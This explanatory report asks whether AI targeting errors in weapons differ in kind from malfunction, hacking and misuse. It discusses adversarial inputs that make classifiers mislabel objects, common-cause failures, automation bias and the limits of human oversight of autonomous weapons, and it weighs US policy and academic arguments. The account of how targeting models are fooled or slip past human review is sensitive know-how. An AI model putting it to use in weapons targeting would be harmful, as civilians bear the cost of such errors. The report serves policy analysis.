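# Do AI targeting errors differ in kind from the malfunction, hacking and misuse of other weapons?

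## What counts as a targeting error, and what "different in kind" could mean

A *targeting error* is the use of force against a person or object that the people responsible did not mean to attack, or would not have attacked had they known what it was. Most of the known causes are old, such as broken parts, outdated databases and crews misreading their screens. In recent years armed forces have also begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and choose targets. They rely largely on trained models, which are programs that learn from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These models also make mistakes, and people who study weapons disagree about whether those mistakes differ in kind from the older ones. The rules that militaries should adopt depend partly on the answer.

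Suppose a missile destroys a civilian bus. It may have been aimed at a rocket launcher in the next field and veered onto the road because a guidance fin jammed. That would be a *malfunction*, which means a part or program fails to do what its design requires. A software bug is also a malfunction.

Or the missile worked, but an intruder had changed the coordinates in the planning computer. The intruder got in through a *cyber vulnerability*, a weakness in software, hardware or procedure that lets an attacker enter a system or alter what it does. Weapons without AI can have such weaknesses too, as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, documented in 2018.

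Or the display was correct and the crew misread it, which is ordinary human error.

The commander may instead have known that the vehicle was a bus and ordered the strike anyway. This is *misuse*, which means using a working weapon unlawfully, recklessly or outside its approved conditions. A deliberate attack on a bus is a crime rather than a targeting error, because the commander hit what he meant to hit. Misuse still belongs in the comparison, because a reckless commander who fires without checking does cause targeting errors.

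In the last version, a classifier (a trained model that sorts images into categories) labeled the bus a missile launcher, which led to the strike. The system had not malfunctioned or been hacked. This is a *model error*, a wrong output from a trained AI model that is running exactly as built.

Real cases can mix these routes. For example, a model may mislabel the bus, a tired crew may accept the label, and a hurried commander may skip the second check. After a strike such as the one in 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, investigators have to start from the damage and look for the route that led to it.

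The closest official American term is *unintended engagement*. *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which sets US Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, applies it when US forces strike a person or thing that the commander or operator "did not intend" to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This wording leaves a gap that matters for AI, because a crew who fire at a bus they take for a launcher do, in a sense, intend to hit that object and are wrong only about what it is. The definition of a targeting error given above includes the words "had they known what it was" so that it clearly covers such cases, and most model errors would be of this kind.

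In the same glossary, the department defines a *failure* as a loss of intended function, or a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. Its single list of possible causes includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, cyberattacks, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The list has no separate entry for model error, though the general definition would cover it. This list is weak evidence that AI errors are nothing new, because the department's stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still completing missions, and for that purpose it can group causes that have little in common.

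### From sensor to strike

A target usually comes either from a database, where analysts have recorded its coordinates and what the site is for, or from a sensor, such as a drone camera or radar, that picks it up on the day. Someone then has to establish what the object is, exactly where it is, whether the law permits an attack, and who else is nearby. Planners match a weapon to the target and a commander approves the strike. The weapon flies to the coordinates or homes in with its own seeker, and analysts assess the damage afterwards. An early mistake carries through all the later steps unless someone stops it. If a bus is mislabelled at the start, accurate coordinates and a reliable missile only make it more likely to be hit.

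AI is now used at several of these steps. Around 2019 a military model could count 20 people in a drone image. Newer systems built on large language models can also identify that none of the 20 were there the day before and that they are standing beside a particular type of vehicle, which comes close to a first draft of the intelligence report, an expert told Good Morning America (2026). An error in such a draft can give an analyst a plausible but false account of what the people are doing, rather than just a wrong count.

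Further along the chain, software merges data from many sources and proposes targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), separates this "orchestration" layer from the AI on board a drone. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through chatbots. Its American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting, which the Pentagon made a formal program in March 2026. The paper describes automatic target recognition on board drones as already routine in Ukraine.

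### Who picks the target

The US categories of autonomy depend on the human operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the common phrases about a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The table adds AI targeting aids, which are not weapons.

| Category | Who picks the target | How it could hit the bus |
|---|---|---|
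| AI targeting aid | A person, using software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets | The software lists the bus as a launcher and an officer orders a strike, with any weapon |
| Semi-autonomous weapon (in the loop) | An operator, who selects or approves each target or specific group | The operator selects a launcher and the missile's seeker locks onto the bus beside it |
| Supervised autonomous weapon (on the loop) | The weapon, while an operator watches and can stop it | The weapon picks the bus and the operator does not react in time |
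| Fully autonomous weapon (out of the loop) | The weapon, once someone has activated it | The weapon picks the bus and nobody is in a position to stop it |

Under the directive, a supervised weapon is a type of autonomous weapon because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human approval. The difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is smaller than it looks. An operator who sends a missile against a particular formation of tanks is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the instruction is to hit any tank of a certain model, the operator has named a type and not a "specific target group", and the weapon selects the individual tank. People routinely conflate these terms, as Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, complained in July 2026.

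Most documented military use of AI in targeting involves the aids. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were "not yet in widespread development". A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, as quoted in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian. The evidence on Russia is less clear. Bondar and Mande write at one point that nobody has fielded a drone with complete autonomy, and at another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

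This may not last. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision says that humans now initiate actions, and it describes future systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It also says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The difference between an aid and a weapon also matters legally, because Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The directive's testing rules cover the classifier that mistook the bus if it sits inside a missile, but apparently not if it runs on a computer in a headquarters. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to close this gap by counting software as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets through the munitions it commands. That change would still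 leave out an aid whose user makes the final choice.

Softer guidance does cover the aids. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated a memo with six tenets of "responsible AI", including real-time monitoring. GAO recently surveyed officials working on 10 AI weapons and tools, out of more than 300 AI projects, and officials on four of the 10 said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports these results and the review director's remark that the tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

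### Which version of the directive applies

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, judged that the new text revised the old one without radically changing it. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered another update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The definitions given here come from the 2023 version, the latest known to be public, and a newer text may have replaced them.

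The 2023 text's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate" precisely. The government's position, which the Congressional Research Service quotes from a 2018 white paper, is that the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and the requirement does not oblige anyone to control the weapon by hand. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase more specific in a June 2026 draft defense bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what the draft would require, including means for an operator to intervene or terminate, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central repository of failures and near misses.

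### Five tests of a difference in kind

People who argue about whether AI targeting errors are "different in kind" often mean different things by the phrase. Five tests distinguish these meanings. The tests are this report's own way of organizing the debate, not an established scheme.

*Does the error have a new cause?* An engineer can find the fault in the jammed fin by comparing it with its drawing, and a programmer can often trace a bug to a line of code. The classifier contains no written rule about buses. Training adjusted a very large number of numerical settings until the model's answers fitted its examples, and those settings produce wrong labels in the same way as right ones. Wrong labels are more likely under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data that developers used to train and test the model and the data it receives in use. For example, a model that learned to identify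 launchers from desert photographs might be given an image of a bus with a roof rack in snow. They are also more likely with an *adversarial input*, an object, image or signal that someone has arranged to make the model mislabel it. Armies have long fooled human observers with decoys, so it is debatable how much of this is new.

*Can anyone foresee it?* Testers can measure how often a classifier is wrong on a set of images, just as they can measure how often fins jam. They can usually also say under what conditions a fin will jam, such as ice or a certain load. The dispute about AI is over whether they can also predict which buses, in what light, a model will get wrong. Evidently because of some doubt about this, the directive requires reviewers to verify, before a new autonomous weapon enters service, that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data and use. Three of the 10 officials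 in GAO's survey did not know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment.

*How far does it spread?* A jammed fin makes one missile hit a bus, whereas a *common-cause failure* is one flaw that makes many identical systems fail in the same circumstances. Suppose 1,000 missiles each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the expected number per day is one, and the chance of ten or more is roughly one in nine million. If instead all 1,000 share a flaw triggered by weather that occurs on one day in 1,000, the expected number per day is still one, but all the missiles fail together on the day that weather comes. An average failure rate does not distinguish the two fleets. A shared database of coordinates can cause the same kind of failure without any AI, so this test concerns how widely a component is copied as well as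 how it works.

*Can a person catch it?* An officer who sees the original picture may recognize that the supposed launcher is a bus, but one who sees only the word "launcher" and a set of coordinates can't. Even an officer who sees the picture may miss the error because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An error that a competent reviewer would normally notice is far less worrying than one that looks exactly like a correct answer.

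*Can someone be held responsible?* For the other four routes, an investigator can start with the manufacturer or maintenance crew, the intruder, the people at the display, and the commander, respectively. A classifier's error may involve the people who collected its training images, those who tested it, the officials who approved it and the officer who relied on it, and each of them may have done the job properly. The White House's June 2026 memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable at every level of command. That settles who must answer for the strike within the organization, but not whether any of them was at fault.

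An error can differ in kind by some of these tests but not others. Model error might have a new cause but be easy to predict and catch, in which case the new cause would matter more to engineers than to lawmakers. Or it might be new only in how far it spreads, and that could be reason enough for strict controls.

A large difference of degree can therefore justify different rules without any difference in kind. Suppose an officer reviews proposed targets for eight hours a day, from a source that is wrong one time in a hundred. With ten proposals a day, she has 48 minutes for each, and a wrong one reaches her about every ten days. With 1,000 proposals, she has 29 seconds for each, and about ten are wrong every day. The source and the task are the same in kind, but a safeguard that worked in the first case has probably stopped working in the second. A whole force could face the larger number,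 though many reviewers would share the work. Antena 3 puts the American total for the first day of the war in Iran at more than 1,000 targets.

Parts of US policy already work this way. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles. When engineers modify an approved weapon, it must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures now "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The Pentagon can apply this test without first deciding whether the modified weapon is a new kind of thing.

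## The case that AI targeting errors are a new kind of error

The most developed argument that AI targeting errors are a new kind of error comes from Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Scharre's argument is about weapons that act without a person's approval, whether or not they use AI. He concludes that these weapons carry a "qualitatively different degree of risk".

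His comparison is narrower than that phrase suggests. He compares an autonomous weapon with an equivalent one whose operator must approve each target, not with weapons in general. He also assumes that the autonomous weapon works properly and lawfully under most conditions, so his argument is only about the cases where it doesn't.

### How much damage one failure can do

Scharre starts by defining control of a machine that runs by itself. The operator must be able to predict where the machine will fail, keep it out of those situations, and correct it when it does fail. A failure is a loss of this control, meaning the machine no longer does what the operator intends. A jammed fin, a software bug, a hacker and a classifier that mistakes a bus for a launcher can all cause failure in this sense, because the definition doesn't depend on the cause. Scharre's claim is therefore mainly about consequences,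 and it could be true even if none of the causes were new.

He measures the consequences by *damage potential*, the harm a failing weapon could do before anyone can correct it. This depends partly on how hazardous the task is. A 2,000-pound bomb is more dangerous than a taser, and a weapon that hunts people endangers civilians more than one that hunts radars. Damage potential also depends on how long it takes before someone can intervene, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it has and how far it can travel.

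A made-up case shows how Scharre's factors combine, though he gives no formula. Suppose a drone with six missiles starts to mistake buses for launchers and fires one at a bus every five minutes. If an operator notices and shuts it down 12 minutes after the first shot, it has fired three missiles. If it is out of radio contact, it fires all six. If it needs approval for each shot, an alert operator may miss the first mistake but can refuse the second request.

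So the operator may not prevent the first wrong strike. Scharre calls the operator a fail-safe, who limits the damage after things have started to go wrong. Stepping in takes time and attention. He says a passenger who could in theory grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic has only "the illusion of control".

The last step is to add up all the weapons of one type in operation, because a common-cause failure could affect them all at once. People vary more than copies of a program do, so although one soldier's mistake can kill many people, thousands of soldiers along a front are very unlikely to make the same mistake. In the worst cases Scharre describes, a whole fleet fails together and kills large numbers of civilians or its own side's troops.

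### Four weapons with the same flaw

Scharre applies this to four weapons that attack radars. Two of them exist today. HARM is an American missile that homes in on a radar, and the Harpy is an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it finds a radar and then dives into it. The other two are hypothetical drones. All four could use the same sensor and targeting algorithm, and he supposes that the algorithm fails in the same way in each, mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

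| Weapon | Who picks the target | Room for the flaw to matter | What one faulty weapon can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM homing missile | The operator, who fires at a known or likely radar | About four and a half minutes of flight and a narrow field of view | Hit one wrong object |
| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon, within an area the operator chose | More than two and a half hours over a wide area | Hit one wrong object, with a higher chance of finding one |
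| Semi-autonomous drone | A remote operator, who approves each radar the drone finds | A wide search, but a narrow strike after each approval | Send one missile astray before the operator can halt the attacks |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours, over thousands of miles | Hit wrong objects until its missiles run out |

A faulty Harpy destroys no more than a faulty HARM, but it stays in the air more than 30 times as long, so it is more likely to encounter something it will mistake for a radar. After the first error, operators can stop launching Harpies, though they may be unable to recall those already flying. The autonomous drone can also make several wrong strikes. If ten such drones, each carrying four missiles, are out of contact, a shared flaw could cause up to 40 wrong strikes.

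The decision at launch also changes. Someone who fires a HARM at a particular radar can consider whether it stands in a city, but someone who launches a Harpy can only judge whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general. The autonomous drone could make a further error, starting a war that nobody had ordered. It can return to base, so commanders might send it on patrol during a crisis, and it could then correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it.

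Most of the differences in this comparison are differences of degree, because flight time, ammunition and reach are quantities. The best candidate for a difference in kind is whether a person approves each target. A person who does has a chance to catch an error before every strike. Without that approval, the same flaw can keep causing strikes until the weapon runs out of ammunition or targets.

The difference disappears if the operator approves whatever appears on the screen, because the semi-autonomous drone can then do as much damage as the autonomous one. Scharre says in a footnote that he assumes the operator has enough information for an informed decision, as opposed to "pro forma approval". The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) was less confident in the fail-safe in a 2016 safety paper. According to UNIDIR's (2021) summary of that paper, autonomous weapons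 may pose "novel, unintended forms of hazard", and teams of humans and machines would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm.

### Mistakes no person would make

According to Scharre, a complex autonomous system may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, so he rejects the common idea that such systems are simply "unpredictable". But nobody can check the system's behavior under all conditions, so operators become less sure where it will fail and find it harder to avoid those situations.

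Ordinary software can have this problem too. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, a failure that testing had not revealed. Scharre thinks that neural networks, the kind of trained model now standard for recognizing images, make the problem worse because even their designers often cannot tell how a network reached an answer. He cites a 2015 study of networks that generally identified objects about as well as people did. When the networks were shown images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, they identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. He writes that some mistakes are inevitable, but that the way the networks made these is "completely alien to humans".

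People can often anticipate one another's mistakes because they know what confuses people. A commander might expect a tired lookout to confuse a bus with a truck at dusk, and plan for it. That experience is little help with the errors that Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini describe in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (2022). After researchers slightly altered some pictures, neural networks took school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. They point out that a human operator would never mistake the bus in the altered picture for an ostrich.

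Someone had tampered with those pictures, so they are weak evidence about mistakes in ordinary use. Amoroso and colleagues' second argument, that AI systems are brittle, does apply to ordinary use. Brittle systems work within a narrow set of assumptions and can fail badly when circumstances change. Even if autonomous weapons one day make fewer mistakes on average than competent, conscientious soldiers, the remaining mistakes may include disasters that a person in the decision loop might have avoided.

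Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives a real example that apparently involved no tampering. In an October 2020 video, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated a targeting algorithm that he said could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets.

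However, a strange mistake is often easy to notice. An officer watching that video will probably see that one of the targets is a tree. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that fire without approval, and Amoroso and colleagues use it to defend the human fail-safe. It is weaker against an AI targeting aid that shows the officer its evidence.

Some targeting aids produce no image for a reviewer to check. Israel's Lavender system gives individual people a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), which relies on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A reviewer cannot tell at a glance when such a score is absurd.

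### Failures that testing did not reveal

Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at UNIDIR, traces the problem to data. In UNIDIR's (2021) announcement of his report *Known Unknowns*, he says that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous systems are "unique" because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". He reasons that these systems act on data they collect from their surroundings, and a battlefield is more varied than any sample developers can build and test with. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common problems: the data may be incomplete, of low quality or false, or may differ from the data used in development, which is called distribution shift.

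Soldiers can work around a flaw they know about. If tests show that a camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error, Popular Science explains. But an infrared sensor might mistake the heat of clustered radiators for people, and if no test had revealed that flaw, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

The argument also covers software that only informs people. Holland Michel gives the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Troops who act on that rating might not know it was wrong, and in a fast-moving fight they might not have time to check.

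"Unforeseeable" here means that everyone can foresee that some failure will occur but not which one, hence the report's title. The F-22 failure fits that description fairly well, so "unique" is too strong. It would be safer to say that a system has more failures of this sort the more it has to interpret its surroundings. For example, a missile that flies to fixed coordinates cannot mistake radiators for people.

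A related argument is that unpredictability is itself a risk. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues write that it "particularly stands out" among the challenges of AI systems. They concede that unpredictable systems are not new, and that the computing pioneers Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel were already debating the predictability of AI in 1960. They also regard predictability as a matter of degree. A weapon that learns from its encounters may both perform better and become harder to predict, though its hardware and software still limit what it can do.

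Analysts usually rate a risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Blanchard and colleagues also consider how good the evidence for the likelihood is, so a weapon's unpredictability can raise its risk rating. If analysts put the chance of a wrong strike between 0% and 20% but have only weak evidence, the method allows them to rate that risk like one with a chance of 20% to 40% and strong evidence. In the paper's illustrative table, that change moves a "serious" harm from negligible to high risk. Two weapons with the same estimated error rate could therefore deserve different rules if testers have much less reason to trust one of the estimates.

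The idea builds on *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (2022), in which Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues argue that even an AI system designed and developed without mistakes may produce results that are "formally correct (but unwanted)" and that no one could have foreseen when it entered use. This is close to the definition of a model error. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies the same reasoning to large language models that advise commanders, and adds that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. If evaluation can reduce it enough, model error begins to look like an ordinary engineering risk.

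### Autonomy and learning are separate

Two different properties run through these arguments, autonomy and learning from examples. A weapon can have either without the other.

| | Written rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approves each target** | HARM | A classifier flags possible threats and an officer decides |
| **The weapon selects its own targets** | Harpy | The same classifier sits in an armed drone that fires without approval |

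The right-hand column follows an example from *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026). A security force's classifier flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. Then the same classifier makes the same mistake inside an autonomous weapon that is out of radio range, so nobody can stop the attack. No one predicted the error because the classifier's behavior was learned, and no one stopped it because the weapon was autonomous. Learning and autonomy also make each other more dangerous. Commanders could normally reduce the risk of autonomy by restricting where and when they use the weapon, but they cannot choose the right restrictions if they do not know what the classifier gets wrong.

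People who don't distinguish the two properties can easily use evidence about one to support a claim about the other. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) criticizes current definitions for covering very many weapons with widely different capabilities and problems. Wood and colleagues make a similar point about the term "AI", and argue that criticisms of one military system often do not apply to another. For example, a targeting aid may tempt officers to hand over a moral decision, while the worry about a missile that only chooses its final aim point within limits set by people is mostly reliability.

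Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) make the main argument about learning in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They say the rules for older autonomous weapons were written for machines that follow fixed instructions, whereas trained models are harder to interpret, may behave differently as their inputs change, and may get worse after they enter service. In one of their examples, a model is trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate parts of Europe. It may do badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them, because developers kept adjusting it until it did well in Europe.

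Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, as an older weapon that behaves predictably, while Scharre uses it as an example of higher risk. Both can be right, because operators may know exactly what a Harpy's sensor responds to and still be unable to call it back. The increase in risk Scharre describes therefore began decades before modern AI, and anyone who thinks AI errors are a new kind of error needs a further argument about machine learning.

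Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose special oversight for any system that needs machine learning to work and helps select targets or advises on lethal force, with or without human approval. This would cover targeting aids, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. They also object that the directive does not specify how large a model update must be before officials have to review the weapon again, or how often officials should re-evaluate a model that keeps learning.

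Their case has two weak points. First, one of their two criteria for special oversight is that the machine learning poses "AI-specific risks", so the systems they single out have risks that other systems lack partly by definition. Second, much of their evidence is indirect. For example, their scenario of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert is illustrative, and the research they cite for it is about civilian AI, not a recorded military failure.

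### What the view has to show

For AI targeting errors to be new in their cause, models must misread things for different reasons than people do. Errors made when nothing is broken don't establish this, because a healthy, well-trained lookout can make them too. The 2015 study with the static-like images supports a difference, but networks have improved a great deal since. The mistakes that current models make on ordinary military images would be better evidence.

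The claim that AI targeting errors are harder to foresee should be tested by comparing AI with other complex software, not with a jammed fin. Engineers did not foresee that crossing the International Date Line would make the F-22's software fail. The claim therefore needs evidence that, after equally careful testing, engineers know much less about where a trained model will fail than about where a conventional program will.

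Model errors would spread further than other software errors only if copies of a model failed together more often, or in a wider range of situations, than copies of other software do.

Whether a person can catch the error depends on the system. With a fully autonomous weapon, the view holds almost by definition, since nobody reviews the target before the weapon fires. With a targeting aid, the view needs evidence that officers miss a model's errors more often than a human analyst's, even when the model's errors are strange.

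Responsibility may be the hardest test for the view that AI targeting errors are a new kind of error. Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a failure that no one could have specifically anticipated, even though everyone knew some failure would occur. But an artillery commander also knows that some shells will miss, without knowing which ones. Those who hold the view have to explain why ignorance about a model's failures should excuse people when ignorance about the shells does not.

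## The case that they are familiar errors in a new place

People who think AI targeting errors are nothing new can point to the same artillery commander. Gunners choose where to aim, but wind and small differences between rounds affect where each shell lands, so nobody chooses the particular people it hits. A land mine explodes under whoever steps on it, and a homing missile steers toward whatever matches the signal its sensor detects. Michael Horowitz points out in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016) that if homing weapons count as selecting their own targets, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

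This view has two versions. In the first, AI is another imperfect weapon technology, and the question is whether it hits the wrong people more often than the alternatives do. In the second, accidents result from the combination of people, software, procedures and pressure, so it makes little sense to sort them by whether one component uses AI.

An error can be familiar and still be unacceptable, so the precedents don't all favor AI. Most countries have joined a 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, largely because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child.

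### Rules for attacks, not for weapons

The *principle of distinction* in international humanitarian law requires combatants to direct attacks only at military targets, never at civilians. Critics of autonomous weapons say that these weapons cannot reliably tell the two apart, so using them would break the law. Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that the principle mainly restricts attacks, not weapons. Rifles and bombs cannot distinguish anything, and the law doesn't require them to. It requires the people who use them to check what they are attacking, to take feasible precautions, and not to attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law does ban weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, but Wood thinks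 most autonomous weapons pass that test.

Wood's main example is an enemy command center in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work inside, and he assumes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker has a precision-guided bomb and a small autonomous drone with a gun. The bomb would kill everyone in the building. The drone recognizes soldiers by their uniforms, but it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The attacker therefore expects it to kill three to five civilians, mostly cleaners and secretaries. Wood concludes that the law normally requires the attacker to use the drone, because it would achieve the same result with fewer civilian deaths.

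One might object that the bomb kills the cleaner because she is near a target, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and does not make decisions. It carries out a process that the attacker started, much as a shell follows its trajectory. With either weapon, the attacker aims at the command center and knows that some civilians will probably die.

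This is a good argument against a blanket ban but a weaker one for the claim that nothing is new, because the attacker in the example already knows what the drone gets wrong and roughly how many people will die as a result. Scharre and Holland Michel doubt that anyone can know this about a trained model. Wood answers that the less predictable a weapon is, the fewer missions it can lawfully perform, and that commanders can make even an AI-enabled weapon more predictable by restricting its task. However, he sets aside weapons whose learning makes them inherently unpredictable, and many of his examples are older machines such as homing torpedoes, so his strong case that autonomy is familiar does not extend to errors from machine learning.

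Horowitz also limits the comparison with existing weapons. For a single munition, he sees no significant ethical difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, because a person still decides to launch it at something. He is more worried about a drone that patrols for insurgents, because the machine has a larger role in telling people apart. He worries most about a system that plans whole operations, because it might make choices that follow logically from its programming but that the people carrying them out could not predict.

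### The soldier as the standard

An AI targeting system's error rate means little unless it is compared with the error rate of soldiers doing the same task. A system that wrongly flags two civilians in a hundred is an improvement if soldiers wrongly flag four. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), says that even most critics who object to the consequences of autonomous weapons accept this comparison. But he thinks they have in mind an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and stays calm.

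Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, collects psychological research on how people actually perform. These are some of the findings he reports:

| Influence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Stereotypes | In experiments with brief glimpses of armed and unarmed men, participants mistakenly shot Black men more often than white men |
| Holding a gun | Students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to think that other people's objects were guns |
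| Fear | Anxious police officers made almost twice as many wrong decisions about whether to shoot, up to nearly 20 percent |
| Lack of sleep | 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants |
| Anger | Angry American soldiers were more likely than others to kick and hit noncombatants |

Training seems to help less than one might hope. In a realistic simulation of air defense on a ship, experienced officers had the same biases as trainees.

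Some human mistakes also resemble a model's. In 2015 US forces attacked a hospital in Afghanistan run by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing dozens of civilians. They had assumed it was a Taliban base and took its arches as confirmation, because a Taliban base nearby had similar ones. But such arches are common in the region. A classifier could make the same mistake if most of the Taliban bases in its training pictures had arches. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) refers to a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that was supposed to recognize tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. People and models can both rely on a clue that has little to do with what they are looking for, which counts against the claim that AI errors have an entirely new cause.

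Heller offers much less evidence about machines. One system sorted photos of consumer goods into a thousand categories with about 95 percent accuracy, and a security company's product recognized certain types of weapon with nearly 95 percent certainty. Neither result came from a battlefield test, so he is in effect comparing people under severe stress with machines in good conditions. He claims that autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law better than soldiers, not that they already do. Image recognition has improved since 2023, but his argument still needs tests in which soldiers and models do the same task in the same conditions.

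Heller also concedes that people sometimes have an advantage. Human Rights Watch describes a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller agrees that if the guns look real, a person is better able than a machine to understand the mother's fear and recognize the game. He then supposes that the soldier is a terrified recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend killed, in which case the soldier may well shoot.

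Whether a model does better than a soldier depends on which soldier it is compared with. Critics such as Amoroso and Tamburrini ask a weapon to do at least as well as a "competent and conscientious" soldier. Heller's evidence is about soldiers as they are, and a model could do better than the average soldier but worse than a careful one. The average matters more if the realistic alternative to the model is a tired recruit, but Heller's figures on fear and exhaustion are of little relevance if the alternative is a team of rested analysts with an hour to study each target.

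### When the error rates are equal

Suppose soldiers and a model do the same task, and both hit the wrong person ten times in 1,000 strikes. The model still might not be an acceptable replacement, because it may hit different people by mistake.

Wood's command center avoids this problem. Every civilian the drone is expected to kill would also have died in the bombing, so choosing the drone makes no one in the building worse off. That changes if the alternative is a team of soldiers, who would make different mistakes. Suppose the model's errors all fall on people carrying long-handled tools, who make up 5 percent of the civilians in the area. Each of them faces 20 times the risk they would face if the same errors were spread evenly across all civilians. Farmers could reasonably object, even though the total number of deaths is the same.

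In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend autonomous weapons using what they call the "non-aggregative" structure of just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how people may fight. On a non-aggregative view, a lower total of deaths does not by itself justify what happens to each victim. So even someone who favors autonomous weapons may need to ask who bears the risk.

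However, human errors also affect some groups more than others, as the experiments on stereotypes show. AI errors may put different people at risk. Someone who knows a society's prejudices can often guess whom its soldiers will wrongly suspect, but might not guess that a model will flag people carrying mops.

Errors can also come in clusters. If Wood's drone killed no civilians in nine attacks out of ten, but in the tenth strayed into the office building next door and killed 40, the average would still be four, in the middle of his range. But the tenth attack would kill twice as many civilians as he assumed the target could justify.

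People also make clustered errors. Heller describes *groupthink*, the tendency of a close group to agree on one view without seriously considering others, and military units under pressure are especially prone to it. Unlike a common-cause failure, groupthink usually stays within a team or a headquarters. But engineers who find a flaw in a model may be able to correct every copy, whereas the research Heller reviews suggests that it is very hard to train biases out of soldiers.

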